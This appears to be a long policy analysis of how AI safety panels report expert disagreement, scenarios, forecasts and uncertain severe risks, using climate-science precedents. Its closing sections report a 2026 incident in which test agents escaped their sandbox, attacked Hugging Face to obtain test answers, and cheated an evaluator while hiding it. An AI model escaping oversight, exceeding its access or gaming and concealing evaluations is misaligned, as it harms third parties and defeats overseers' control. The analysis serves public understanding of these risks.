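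About 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, but there is no comparable majority on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. In the latest AI Impacts survey, roughly half the researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Koehler found that pairing opposing comments had little effect on readers' sense of expert agreement when experts were divided, so quoting one worried and one unworried AI researcher probably won't distort that sense.

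Reporting only that "some" experts agree and "others" disagree can hide the people in between. In the Chicago poll, 40% of economists agreed that automation and information technology were a central reason for stagnant median wages in the United States, 24% disagreed and 35% were uncertain. A "some" and "others" summary would leave out the uncertain group. On AI catastrophe, it would leave out experts with middling estimates and those who decline to give one.

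The climate lesson applies more directly to narrower claims, for example that criminals use AI to commit fraud or that current models make false statements. A panel that gave contrarians equal weight on either claim would repeat the newspapers' mistake.

Official bodies can create false balance without quoting anyone. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced its statement that there was no scientific evidence linking vaccines to autism with wording that stressed uncertainty. Researchers showed one version or the other to more than 2,900 American adults, and Nautilus' *Vaccine hesitancy in an era of misinformation* reports that those who read the new wording thought side effects more likely. The new wording was misleading because the evidence is strongly against a link. Where experts are unsure, as they are about future AI, readers could be right to see more risk after reading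 similar wording.

### Complaints from both directions

Boykoff and Boykoff could compare newspaper coverage with the IPCC's assessments. The Safety Report and the UN Panel are supposed to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate change, so a critic who thinks they give a view too much or too little space needs some other measure of expert opinion.

One complaint is that catastrophe gets too much attention. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a discussion of the 2026 Safety Report in which a speaker named as Alondra, presumably Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, argued for more attention to "systemic risk". She meant harms such as manipulation, loss of autonomy and anxiety about jobs, which she thought could together threaten democracy. She was asking for a wider view of risk more than accusing anyone of alarmism.

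In September 2026, two members of the UN Panel criticised public rhetoric about AI risk, though not the Panel's own report. The Straits Times quotes Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She was answering a question about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had claimed that the people building AI think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Maria Ressa, a journalist, objected that people had long talked about AI risk as either existential or unimportant. Barral's employer has an interest in calmer language, but Ressa has no obvious interest in it.

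Applied to the reports themselves, the same argument would be that putting a section on loss of control beside one on fraud suggests that the two are equally well established, when the evidence for loss of control comes largely from theory and laboratory tests. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio replies that nobody can be "in total denial" about such risks now that researchers are "starting to see empirical evidence". This is a fair answer to anyone who wants the subject left out, but a model that breaks its instructions in a laboratory is only weak evidence of a catastrophe. There is also little sign that the reports have made governments preoccupied with extinction. The 2025 edition was meant to inform that year's AI summit in Paris, but Knott says in his slides that it didn't. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* notes that policymakers there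 moved away from existential risk.

The opposite complaint is that the reports dilute serious warnings. Anyone who shares Coxon's view would find the Safety Report's remark that some risks "remain more uncertain but could be severe" badly understated, though Coxon himself was not criticising either report. The commentary in Tech Policy Press does criticise the UN Panel, for smoothing over its members' disagreements. If the most worried members accepted milder wording for the sake of a "broad consensus", their warnings were diluted. But the least worried members may have conceded just as much, and outsiders can't tell whether they did.

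Bengio defends restraint on the grounds that when one person shouts about AI risk, "someone else can also shout very loudly". Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the Panel for neither reducing AI to a threat nor promoting one-sided optimism. But a report can be moderate in tone and still inaccurate, as the newspapers were.

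Much of this dispute depends on the choice of experts. A long section on loss of control looks excessive to readers who go by the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, but short to those who go by the much higher estimates of safety specialists. A panel could answer both complaints better if it stated whose views it was summarising.

### Four ways to rewrite the sentence

The 2026 Safety Report's passage on whether new jobs will offset those lost to AI uses the form "some... others...", which Computer Weekly kept in its summary. The table shows four ways to improve the passage. The figures in the first row and the groupings in the second are invented.

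| Remedy | Rewritten sentence | What the panel must know |
|---|---|---|
| Counts or percentages | "Of 80 labour economists who answered our survey, 48 expect new jobs to offset the losses by 2035, 12 expect a large fall in employment and 20 cannot say." | Whom to count as an expert, and how many did not answer |
| Described groups | "Most economists who study past automation expect an offset. Most AI researchers who expect machines to match people at nearly every task by 2035 expect a large fall." | Which views go with which field or assumption |
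| Reasons for each view | "Those who expect an offset point out that earlier technologies created new kinds of work. Those who expect a fall argue that AI may learn the new work as fast as people do." | The best argument on each side, but not how many people accept it |
| Current and future systems | "Studies up to late 2025 found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for junior writers. Economists disagree about the effects by 2035." | What researchers have measured, when, and where extrapolation begins |

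Counts are the most precise way to report a range of views, and they can include experts who are undecided. They require a survey, which takes time, and they measure opinion rather than evidence. If the 48 economists all rely on the same three studies, the count adds little to what the studies show. Where people disagree about who the experts are, as with loss of control, the panel should give a separate count for each group.

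Describing the groups takes less work, and a government can often see from the description why the views differ. But readers may not use the description to weigh the views. In Imundo's experiments, contrarian views lowered perceived agreement regardless of the source's expertise.

A panel can give reasons without knowing how many people hold each view, so it can use this remedy even for the most speculative risks. But two arguments of equal length appear to have equal numbers of supporters. Given what Schmid and colleagues found about warnings, it might help to add a sentence such as "The space given to each argument does not reflect how many experts accept it."

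Separating current from future systems is the easiest remedy, because a panel needs to date its evidence anyway. It also stops readers from applying agreement about today's systems to later ones, or doubts about later systems to today's. But separation alone still leaves "economists disagree" in the part about future systems.

The remedies work better together. A passage on loss of control might read as follows, again with invented figures:

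"Systems available in December 2025 lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Experts disagree about systems that may exist by 2035. Of 200 machine-learning researchers who answered our survey, 90 put the chance of a permanent loss of control by 2035 below 1%, 70 put it between 1% and 10%, and 40 put it above 10%. Researchers with low estimates mostly expect developers to find and fix dangerous behaviour in time, while those with high estimates mostly expect systems to conceal it."

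A panel without a survey could drop only the figures and the two uses of "mostly", and add that it does not know how many experts hold each view.

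## Scenarios and forecasts of AI capabilities

A panel that separates current AI systems from future ones still has to address what AI will be able to do in 2030. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues do this with four OECD scenarios, which have no probabilities attached, and a handful of forecasts with dates and numbers, most of them from the Forecasting Research Institute. Enough has happened since the report's December 2025 cut-off to test both the scenarios and the forecasts.

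### How the OECD built its scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues wrote the scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) for the OECD. They reviewed research available up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and asked an OECD expert group to comment on the drafts. Bengio was one of the nine, and the Safety Report's writing team also contributed, so the inclusion of the scenarios in the Safety Report is not independent support for them.

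Hobbs and colleagues summarise each scenario mainly in words, but they also extrapolated a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long software tasks take skilled humans, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time.

| Scenario | What happens after 2025 | Historical analogue | Growth in task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
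| Progress stalls | Existing training methods reach their limits, or investment collapses | The speed of passenger aircraft | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Developers have already found the easy improvements, and investors see lower returns | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Computing power, data and algorithms improve at the recent pace | Moore's law for computer chips | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
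| Progress accelerates | New breakthroughs arrive and AI helps to develop better AI | The cost of DNA sequencing | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

The scenarios also have variants in which some abilities improve much faster than others. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems handle creative work and multi-step tasks but cannot durably learn anything outside their training data.

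Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. Their interviews with nine specialists did produce a rough central view of AI performance in 2030, with answers that matched the "progress slows" and "progress continues" scenarios. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence in that range, while others doubted that AI would match humans even decades from now.

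Bengio and colleagues reprint the scenarios but omit that the specialists' expectations clustered around the middle two. Nine interviews are a poor basis for a probability, but they could have added one sentence, such as "the nine specialists we interviewed mostly expected something between scenarios 2 and 3." A ministry with time to plan for only two scenarios would then have known which to choose.

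### What the growth rules assume

The figures in the last column come from simple arithmetic. Hobbs and colleagues start from 137 minutes, the task length of the best system in 2025. If progress continues, that length doubles about eight times by mid-2030:

137 × 2⁸ ≈ 35,000 minutes, or about 24 days.

These are days of 24 hours. A person who works eight hours a day would need 73 working days for such a task, or more than three months. Reading "24 days" as working days would understate the length of the AI's tasks in this scenario by a factor of three. The two days under "progress slows" equal six working days.

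The fourth rule has a stranger consequence. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

If each doubling were 10% faster than the last, task lengths would become infinite in under six years. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by stopping at tasks of one month, because they think the measure means little beyond that. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and calculate dates for other values. The fourth scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The date of human-level AI therefore varies by a decade depending on a number that nobody has measured, and the Safety Report gives neither the number nor the range of dates.

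### Software tasks in 2026

Bengio and colleagues projected that if task lengths kept doubling every seven months, AI systems could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027, and several days by 2030, with an 80% success rate. METR measured task lengths of about three hours in May 2026, earlier than projected, because they were doubling faster than every seven months.

The OECD's rules were no more accurate. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete 26-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. From that starting point, the four rules project a task length nine months later of 52 minutes if progress stalls, 61 if it slows, 63 if it continues and 65 if it accelerates. The measured length was almost three times the highest projection.

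Some of the gap comes from a change in measurement. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, which raised its figure for GPT-5 at 50% success from 137 to 214 minutes. If the figure at 80% success rose in proportion, the rules would give between 81 and 101 minutes for May 2026, still far below three hours.

METR estimated that a model it tested in March 2026 had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, four times the level in the "progress stalls" scenario for 2030. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. This makes the exact figure doubtful but gives little reason to think it is below four hours.

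For software, then, AI passed the first scenario's 2030 level within weeks of the Safety Report's publication. AI could still plateau after advancing rapidly until 2027, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but at a much higher level than they describe. A ministry that took "progress stalls" to mean that it could plan for the AI of 2025 would be badly prepared.

The figures don't establish that "progress accelerates" is under way either, since that scenario requires AI to learn seamlessly on the job and to match people at nearly all mental work. AI is unusually easy to train on software because a computer can check whether code runs. METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes real projects hard, as Bengio and colleagues warn. The software results fit the fourth scenario best, and progress in robotics could still fit the second.

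Experts have forecast slower progress than the measured trend suggests. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so at the old pace of seven months per doubling, AI would get there around March 2027. The experts' date implies a much sharper slowdown than the "progress slows" scenario does. They may have good reasons to expect one, but a panel that quotes the date should say that it assumes a break in the trend.

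### The FrontierMath forecast

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI maintains. Bengio and colleagues cite a forecast that gives a 50% chance of AI reaching 55% accuracy on its "undergraduate-level" problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. At the time, GPT-5 scored about 25% on the benchmark. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the best score had reached 88%.

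The two reports may not describe the same problems. The UN Panel's figure covers Tiers 1 to 3, the benchmark's main tiers. According to the Safety Report's technical supplement, these range from the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, to research questions that take top mathematicians hours or days. If "undergraduate-level" is a loose description of the whole set, the figures are directly comparable. Otherwise, the forecast covered only the easier problems, on which models normally score higher. In both cases, AI passed the 2027 and 2030 marks by mid-2026.

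Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026, after it found errors in 42% of the problems. The Panel's chart stops before then. The correction is unlikely to make the forecast accurate, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% in September 2026 on the corrected version of Tier 4, a harder set of problems.

Other forecasts have also failed. The Panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded that its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

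The implications for forecasts of larger events are less clear. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so a high score is some evidence for their view. But a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI gives this reasoning as a crucial difference between Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, so scores of 88% or 98% do little to settle their dispute.

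### Scoring a forecast

The squared-error score used to measure the accuracy lost by rounding probabilities to words is called the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed a version of it for weather forecasts in 1950. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe, so the score gives them no reason to exaggerate.

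The Safety Report's forecasts of a sudden acceleration in AI progress, 20% from experts and 8% from superforecasters, show how this works.

| Outcome | Experts (20%) | Superforecasters (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64 | (1 − 0.08)² ≈ 0.85 |
| It does not happen | 0.20² = 0.04 | 0.08² ≈ 0.006 |

If the acceleration happened, both groups would score badly, but the experts would be ahead by about 0.21. If it did not happen, the superforecasters would be ahead by only about 0.03. Neither lead alone would be enough to show which group forecasts better.

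Suppose the experts forecast 20% and the superforecasters 8% on each of many similar but independent questions. If 20% were the true probability, the experts' squared error would be lower by an average of (0.20 − 0.08)² = 0.0144 per question. That lead varies so much between questions that, by a rough calculation, it would take about 180 of them for the average to differ from zero by two standard errors. If 8% were the true probability, about 80 questions would be enough. In practice the number would be higher, because questions about AI tend to resolve together. One burst of progress can settle dozens of them in the same direction.

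The figures appear to come from a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute and published in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). It covered only eight experts and ten superforecasters. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest, so one person changing their answer can move it noticeably. Bengio and colleagues call it a pilot study but do not say how many people took part.

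A different problem with the FrontierMath forecast is that a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so nobody can tell from one such forecast whether the forecasters did well. Over many questions, about half the results should land above the median forecast, and it would show a bias if they all did. To judge a single forecast, a reader needs the rest of the distribution. If one expert had given a 30% chance of a score of at least 75% by the end of 2026, and another had given 3%, their Brier scores would be 0.49 and about 0.94 if AI reached that score, although both could have had the same median for 2027.

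*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separates the variation in the panel's forecasts into each expert's stated uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, and finds that each makes up roughly half. This is a reason to print the whole distribution. A panel could print the median expert's 90% range beside the spread of the experts' medians, which would show a government how far the experts were uncertain themselves and how far they disagreed with each other.

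Forecasts are also hard to score when the results take a long time to arrive, so organisers can ask about earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions about the total capacity of very large data centres in 2026, 2027 and 2030. Forecasters whose 2026 figures prove far off will have time to revise their 2030 figures.

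### The dispute over scenario probabilities

Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to judge which were more likely. Its 2001 assessment used them to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published that year, the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that governments cannot weigh a risk without some idea of its probability, and that if experts refuse to estimate it, people who know less will make up their own estimates.

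Readers of AI scenarios could easily treat every option as equally likely. A reader of the OECD's paper would then give a 50% chance to progress stalling or slowing. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios in three groups, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Counting each group as one option, the same reader would give slower progress a one-in-three chance. The evidence about AI is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how each paper divides up the possible futures.

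Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of a physical event from repeated observations, but emissions depend on what people choose to do, and the next century will happen only once. They feared that assigning probabilities would replace an admission of uncertainty with expert opinion that looked more solid than it was.

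Their argument is strongest when the outcome depends on the reader's own choices. It makes little sense to tell a government there is a 30% chance that it will restrict AI development, since the government decides that. The OECD's scenarios have this problem because, according to Hobbs and colleagues, policy could itself cause a stall. The argument is weaker for technical questions, such as whether larger training runs will keep producing better models, because experts can have well-founded views about these even though the outcome will only happen once. A panel could meet much of the objection by giving probabilities that assume a particular policy, for example "if current rules and investment continue".

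In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters described how people can misread a scenario that has no stated probability. RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate researchers developed for their models, implies almost 5°C of warming by 2100. Its designers meant it as a high-risk case, but many researchers, journalists and policymakers treated it as what would happen if governments did nothing more. Hausfather and Peters pointed out that it assumed a fivefold increase in coal use and that about 3°C was more likely under existing policies. They asked researchers to label it an unlikely worst case.

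Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied later in 2020 that actual emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5, and that the scenario was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Explicit probabilities would have helped here as well, because the two sides could have argued about how likely the scenario was for 2050 and for 2100 instead of whether "business as usual" was a fair name for it.

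People can already pick the AI scenario that suits them. A company raising money can correctly say that "progress accelerates" is plausible according to the OECD paper, and an opponent of regulation can correctly say the same of "progress stalls".

Central banking appears to offer a case for scenarios over probabilistic forecasts. Since 1996 the Bank of England had published fan charts, which show an inflation forecast as shaded bands that widen with time. Inflation should fall within the whole fan about nine times in ten. After the Bank failed to foresee inflation rising above 11% in 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His 2024 review advised the Bank to drop the fan charts, which he thought had weak conceptual foundations and received little public attention. He recommended publishing alternative scenarios that would show, for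 example, how the Bank might respond if inflation proved more persistent.

Bernanke's advice applies only partly to AI. He wanted the Bank to keep its central forecast but emphasize it less, and his scenarios were departures from that forecast, so readers would still know what the Bank thought would probably happen. The OECD's four scenarios give readers no such reference point. Bernanke's complaint about fan charts does apply to AI panels that want to publish probabilities, because even a well-constructed distribution is no use to officials who ignore it.

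### Weights, conditions and indicators

A panel can combine the detail of a scenario with the testability of a forecast, most simply by assigning a probability to each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did this in effect when it asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but the question's awkward wording led the institute to correct its report.

The weights experts assign also depend on how they see the scenarios. A comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the institute's baseline scenario assumed faster progress than the forecasting site Metaculus or an earlier expert survey did. Experts who took that baseline as a sensible starting point may have given higher estimates than they would have unprompted. The size of any such effect can't be determined from the answers alone, but organisers could measure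 it by giving half the experts a slower baseline.

The OECD's scenarios would need sharper boundaries before anyone could assign them probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues write that the four scenarios do not cover every plausible future, so some probability would have to be left for other outcomes. A panel could instead use ranges of a measured quantity. For example, it might ask for the probability that the longest software task AI completes half the time in mid-2030 will be one that takes a person less than a week of work, between a week and three months, or longer. These ranges cover every possible result, and the forecasts can be scored in 2030.

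A government can use conditional forecasts to decide how to react to news. In the pilot study on acceleration, the estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. Bengio and colleagues do not specify whose estimate this was, but it was probably that of the superforecasters, who started at 8%. If AI systems reached that level of research ability, a government that relied on the superforecasters could raise its own estimate without waiting for another panel. It would then have reason to take a precaution that is worthwhile only above 10%.

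The two figures also put an upper limit on the probability the forecaster can give the condition. Someone who gives the acceleration an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance under the condition can give the condition at most a 44% chance (8/18), because a higher chance would push the overall figure above 8%. This limit holds for one person's estimates but only roughly for group medians.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score when the condition fails, as happened with the projection for software tasks. Writers can reduce this problem by giving a forecast for each of several conditions. For example, "AI will complete eight-hour tasks by March 2027 if task length doubles every seven months, and by November 2026 if it doubles every four" would have been useful to a reader in May 2026 whichever trend continued.

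Indicators are measurements that show which scenario is unfolding. Bengio and colleagues suggest monitoring tests on real-world tasks, the rate of new algorithms and new kinds of ability, but don't specify which results would point to which scenario. Task length is a poor indicator in the short run. Under the OECD's rules, "progress slows" and "progress continues" differ by a factor of two only after about 28 months, and a smaller difference could easily be measurement error. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath are poor indicators in the long run, because a benchmark can't distinguish fast progress from very fast progress once the best systems score almost 100%.

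The OECD's ratings of AI abilities may work better. They run from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human performance. Hobbs and colleagues give the rating that each scenario implies for 2030. The table shows five of the nine abilities.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
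| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only problem solving and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own reasoning, have a different rating in every scenario. Better language skills would rule out a stall but would not distinguish slow progress from continued progress, and a robot rating of 2 would fit either of the first two scenarios. A panel that could track only two abilities should therefore choose problem solving and metacognition. The ratings involve judgement. The published ones describe the AI of late 2024, so someone would have to repeat them every year. If experts rated AI at 4 for problem solving in 2027, three years before the date in the scenarios' titles, a government could stop planning for the first two scenarios as the OECD describes them.

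## Reporting outcomes that are uncertain but severe

Some of the outcomes that matter most to planners have the least evidence behind them and are easy to report badly. Suppose a coastal city is choosing the height of a sea wall. Experts are fairly confident that the sea will rise by up to 1 metre this century. Some think that collapsing ice could bring 2 metres, but the evidence is poor. An extra metre of wall costs $2 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if the sea rose 2 metres, so it is worth building if the chance of that rise is above 2/50, or 4%. If the panel reports only well-supported findings, it will leave out the 2-metre rise, and the city won't consider whether its chance is above 4%.

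If the panel mentions the 2-metre rise in the same tone as the 1-metre rise, residents may think the two are equally well established. The severity of an outcome can also change how people interpret the word used for its likelihood, so a short mention without context may alarm residents more than the evidence justifies.

Critics have mostly accused climate scientists of saying too little about severe outcomes. David Spratt and Ian Dunlop argue in *What lies beneath* that IPCC reports err on the side of "least drama" and play down the most damaging outcomes. Luke Kemp and colleagues, in *Climate Endgame* (2022), call the possibility of worldwide collapse or human extinction from climate change "dangerously underexplored". Neither claim establishes how likely such outcomes are, but a panel can't estimate their probability if it has decided not to examine them.

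### Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes in the Sixth Assessment

In 2021 the IPCC created a category for such outcomes, called "low-likelihood, high-impact", which covers those whose probability is low or not well known and whose effects on society and ecosystems could be large. Its summary for policymakers lists ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation, some combinations of extreme events, and warming well above the assessed range as examples. It says that these outcomes cannot be ruled out and belong in any risk assessment.

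Sea level projections illustrate the category. Under very high emissions, the IPCC projects a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100. That range includes only processes projected with at least medium confidence, so it leaves out marine ice cliff instability. Floating ice shelves hold back many Antarctic glaciers. If they broke up, they might expose ice cliffs too tall to bear their own weight, which could then collapse one after another.

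*Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis*, an IPCC report, states that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, cannot be ruled out, and gives these figures low confidence. On its chart, a shaded band shows the likely range, and a dashed line above it shows what poorly understood ice processes could add. About a sixth of the projections behind the dashed line go higher, so it is not an upper limit. Some of those projections came from an elicitation by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, who used Cooke's method to weight the judgments of ice-sheet specialists.

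The IPCC also describes the ice-sheet case as a storyline, which is a physically consistent account of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. In this storyline, emissions stay very high, the ice shelves break up earlier than most models project, the glaciers behind them speed up, the cliffs start to fail, and Greenland loses ice faster. The OECD's AI scenarios divide up the range of possible futures, whereas a storyline follows one chain of causes to a bad outcome, so a planner can watch for the early events in that chain.

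### What the earlier omission cost

The IPCC handled the same ice very differently in 2007. The table gives its projected ranges of sea-level rise under high emissions. Each assessment measures the rise from a slightly different starting period.

| Assessment | Main range | Rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 26–59 cm by the 2090s | Left out of the range, with a warning in the text |
| 2013 | 52–98 cm by 2100 | Collapse of parts of Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre |
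| 2021 | 63–101 cm by 2100 | Shown separately, approaching 2 metres, with low confidence |

The IPCC's 2007 report stated that its sea-level range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, that the top would rise by 10 to 20 cm if ice flow grew in step with warming, and that too little was understood to give an upper limit. But the number was easier to quote than the explanation, and because the top of the IPCC's 2001 range had been 88 cm, many people took 59 cm to mean that the danger had shrunk.

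Governments that needed a high-end estimate then had to find their own. A Dutch government committee commissioned a separate study and planned for a rise of up to 130 cm on its coast by 2100, including the sinking of the land. British climate scientists produced an extreme scenario of up to 190 cm for coastal planners. Both countries could afford this work, but a poorer country with a low coastline had little more to rely on than the 59 cm figure and its footnote. So far the harm has been limited to planning and duplicated effort, because the sea has not yet risen enough to overwhelm defences built to the lower figure.

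Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer interviewed IPCC authors to find out how the gap arose. *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012) attributes it partly to new observations that had made the old models look unreliable, and partly to how the IPCC chose its authors and divided the work among them. The IPCC authors published less about the ice's future than their predecessors had, although they knew more about the ice. An AI panel could also publish less as it learns more, since each new finding about how models behave in tests gives its members another reason to distrust the previous estimate.

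### Why the category fits AI badly

Climate scientists disagree about how fast ice cliffs could fail, but few of them expect a 2-metre rise by 2100. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about loss of control. About a quarter of the respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 25% or more, and another quarter put it at 1% or less, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

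Recent statements by well-known experts differ even more. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. In November 2026 he said that an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if laboratories built AI as fast as they could. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

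A panel that classified loss of control as "low-likelihood" would be siding with LeCun on how likely it is. The IPCC's definition would allow this classification because it includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known", but most officials will read only the label. "Uncertain likelihood, high impact" would be more accurate for AI.

The impact is also harder to describe. Glaciologists know roughly how much ice Antarctica holds, so they can convert a collapse into metres of sea level. Loss of control has no such unit. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts it by severity and persistence into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. How likely loss of control is depends heavily on which of these a panel means. Deviation, in which a system departs from its instructions without doing great harm, has already happened many times,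 so it would be wrong to call it unlikely.

### The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

An incident in the summer of 2026 made the question more pressing. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, gives this sequence of events. Around 9 July, the agents broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and moved through OpenAI's systems to the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and attacked it between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July.

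Two models took part in the intrusion, but OpenAI attributes it mainly to one that it used only for internal research. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reports that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher later investigated on OpenAI's premises over six days.

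The UN Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is about the incident. It draws on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel released an advance unedited version on 21 September 2026.

The Panel separates its account of the incident from its interpretation. It reports that agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, with no human directing the individual steps. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the interpretation. In the Panel's view, ordinary AI errors come from missing knowledge or random mistakes and become less common as systems become more competent, but a system whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the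 user's intentions can become more troublesome as it becomes more competent. The Panel calls the incident a documented example of this second pattern.

Other statements concern what the same mechanisms might lead to in more capable agents. The Panel estimates neither a probability nor a date for these outcomes. The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) says that the brief "does not predict severe loss of control" and that the Panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

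A rough calculation with invented figures supports that second point. Suppose safeguards either will or won't keep up with more capable agents. Today's agents are still limited, so people would probably stop an incident like this one in either case, perhaps 95% of the time if safeguards will keep up and 80% if they won't. Someone who started at 50% for each possibility should then move to only about 54% for safeguards keeping up after learning that people stopped the agents. The cheating and concealment are evidence in the other direction.

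The Panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or halting an autonomous AI system. OpenAI could not have stopped an escape that it hadn't noticed, so on a strict reading the incident was a brief loss of control. It doesn't meet the 2026 Safety Report's definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A reader who skips the word "severe" in the Panel's sentence could therefore conclude that the Panel doubts something that has already occurred.

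### How other experts received the brief

The most detailed criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did what its developers built it to do, because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think calling this misalignment shifts blame from the company to the model, and that words such as "sacrifice" credit the agents with motives they cannot have.

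Both sides accept the same events, so much of this dispute is conceptual. The Panel describes cheating as a goal that developers had not assigned, while Tucker and colleagues treat it as a shortcut to the goal they did assign. An experiment could partly separate the two accounts by checking whether similar agents still cheat when they can finish the task honestly. The Panel also partly agrees with its critics, since its press release gives overlooked cybersecurity practices as the "default interpretation". It presents the agents' goals as a further and more serious concern.

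Tucker and colleagues also object to the passage on catastrophe. The Panel writes that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss them as "highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues call this a "presumed neutral position" that still serves to justify concern, and they think legal liability for companies is reason enough to act. Liability is a good answer for damage like Hugging Face's, but a weaker one for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, a limit the Panel itself raises.

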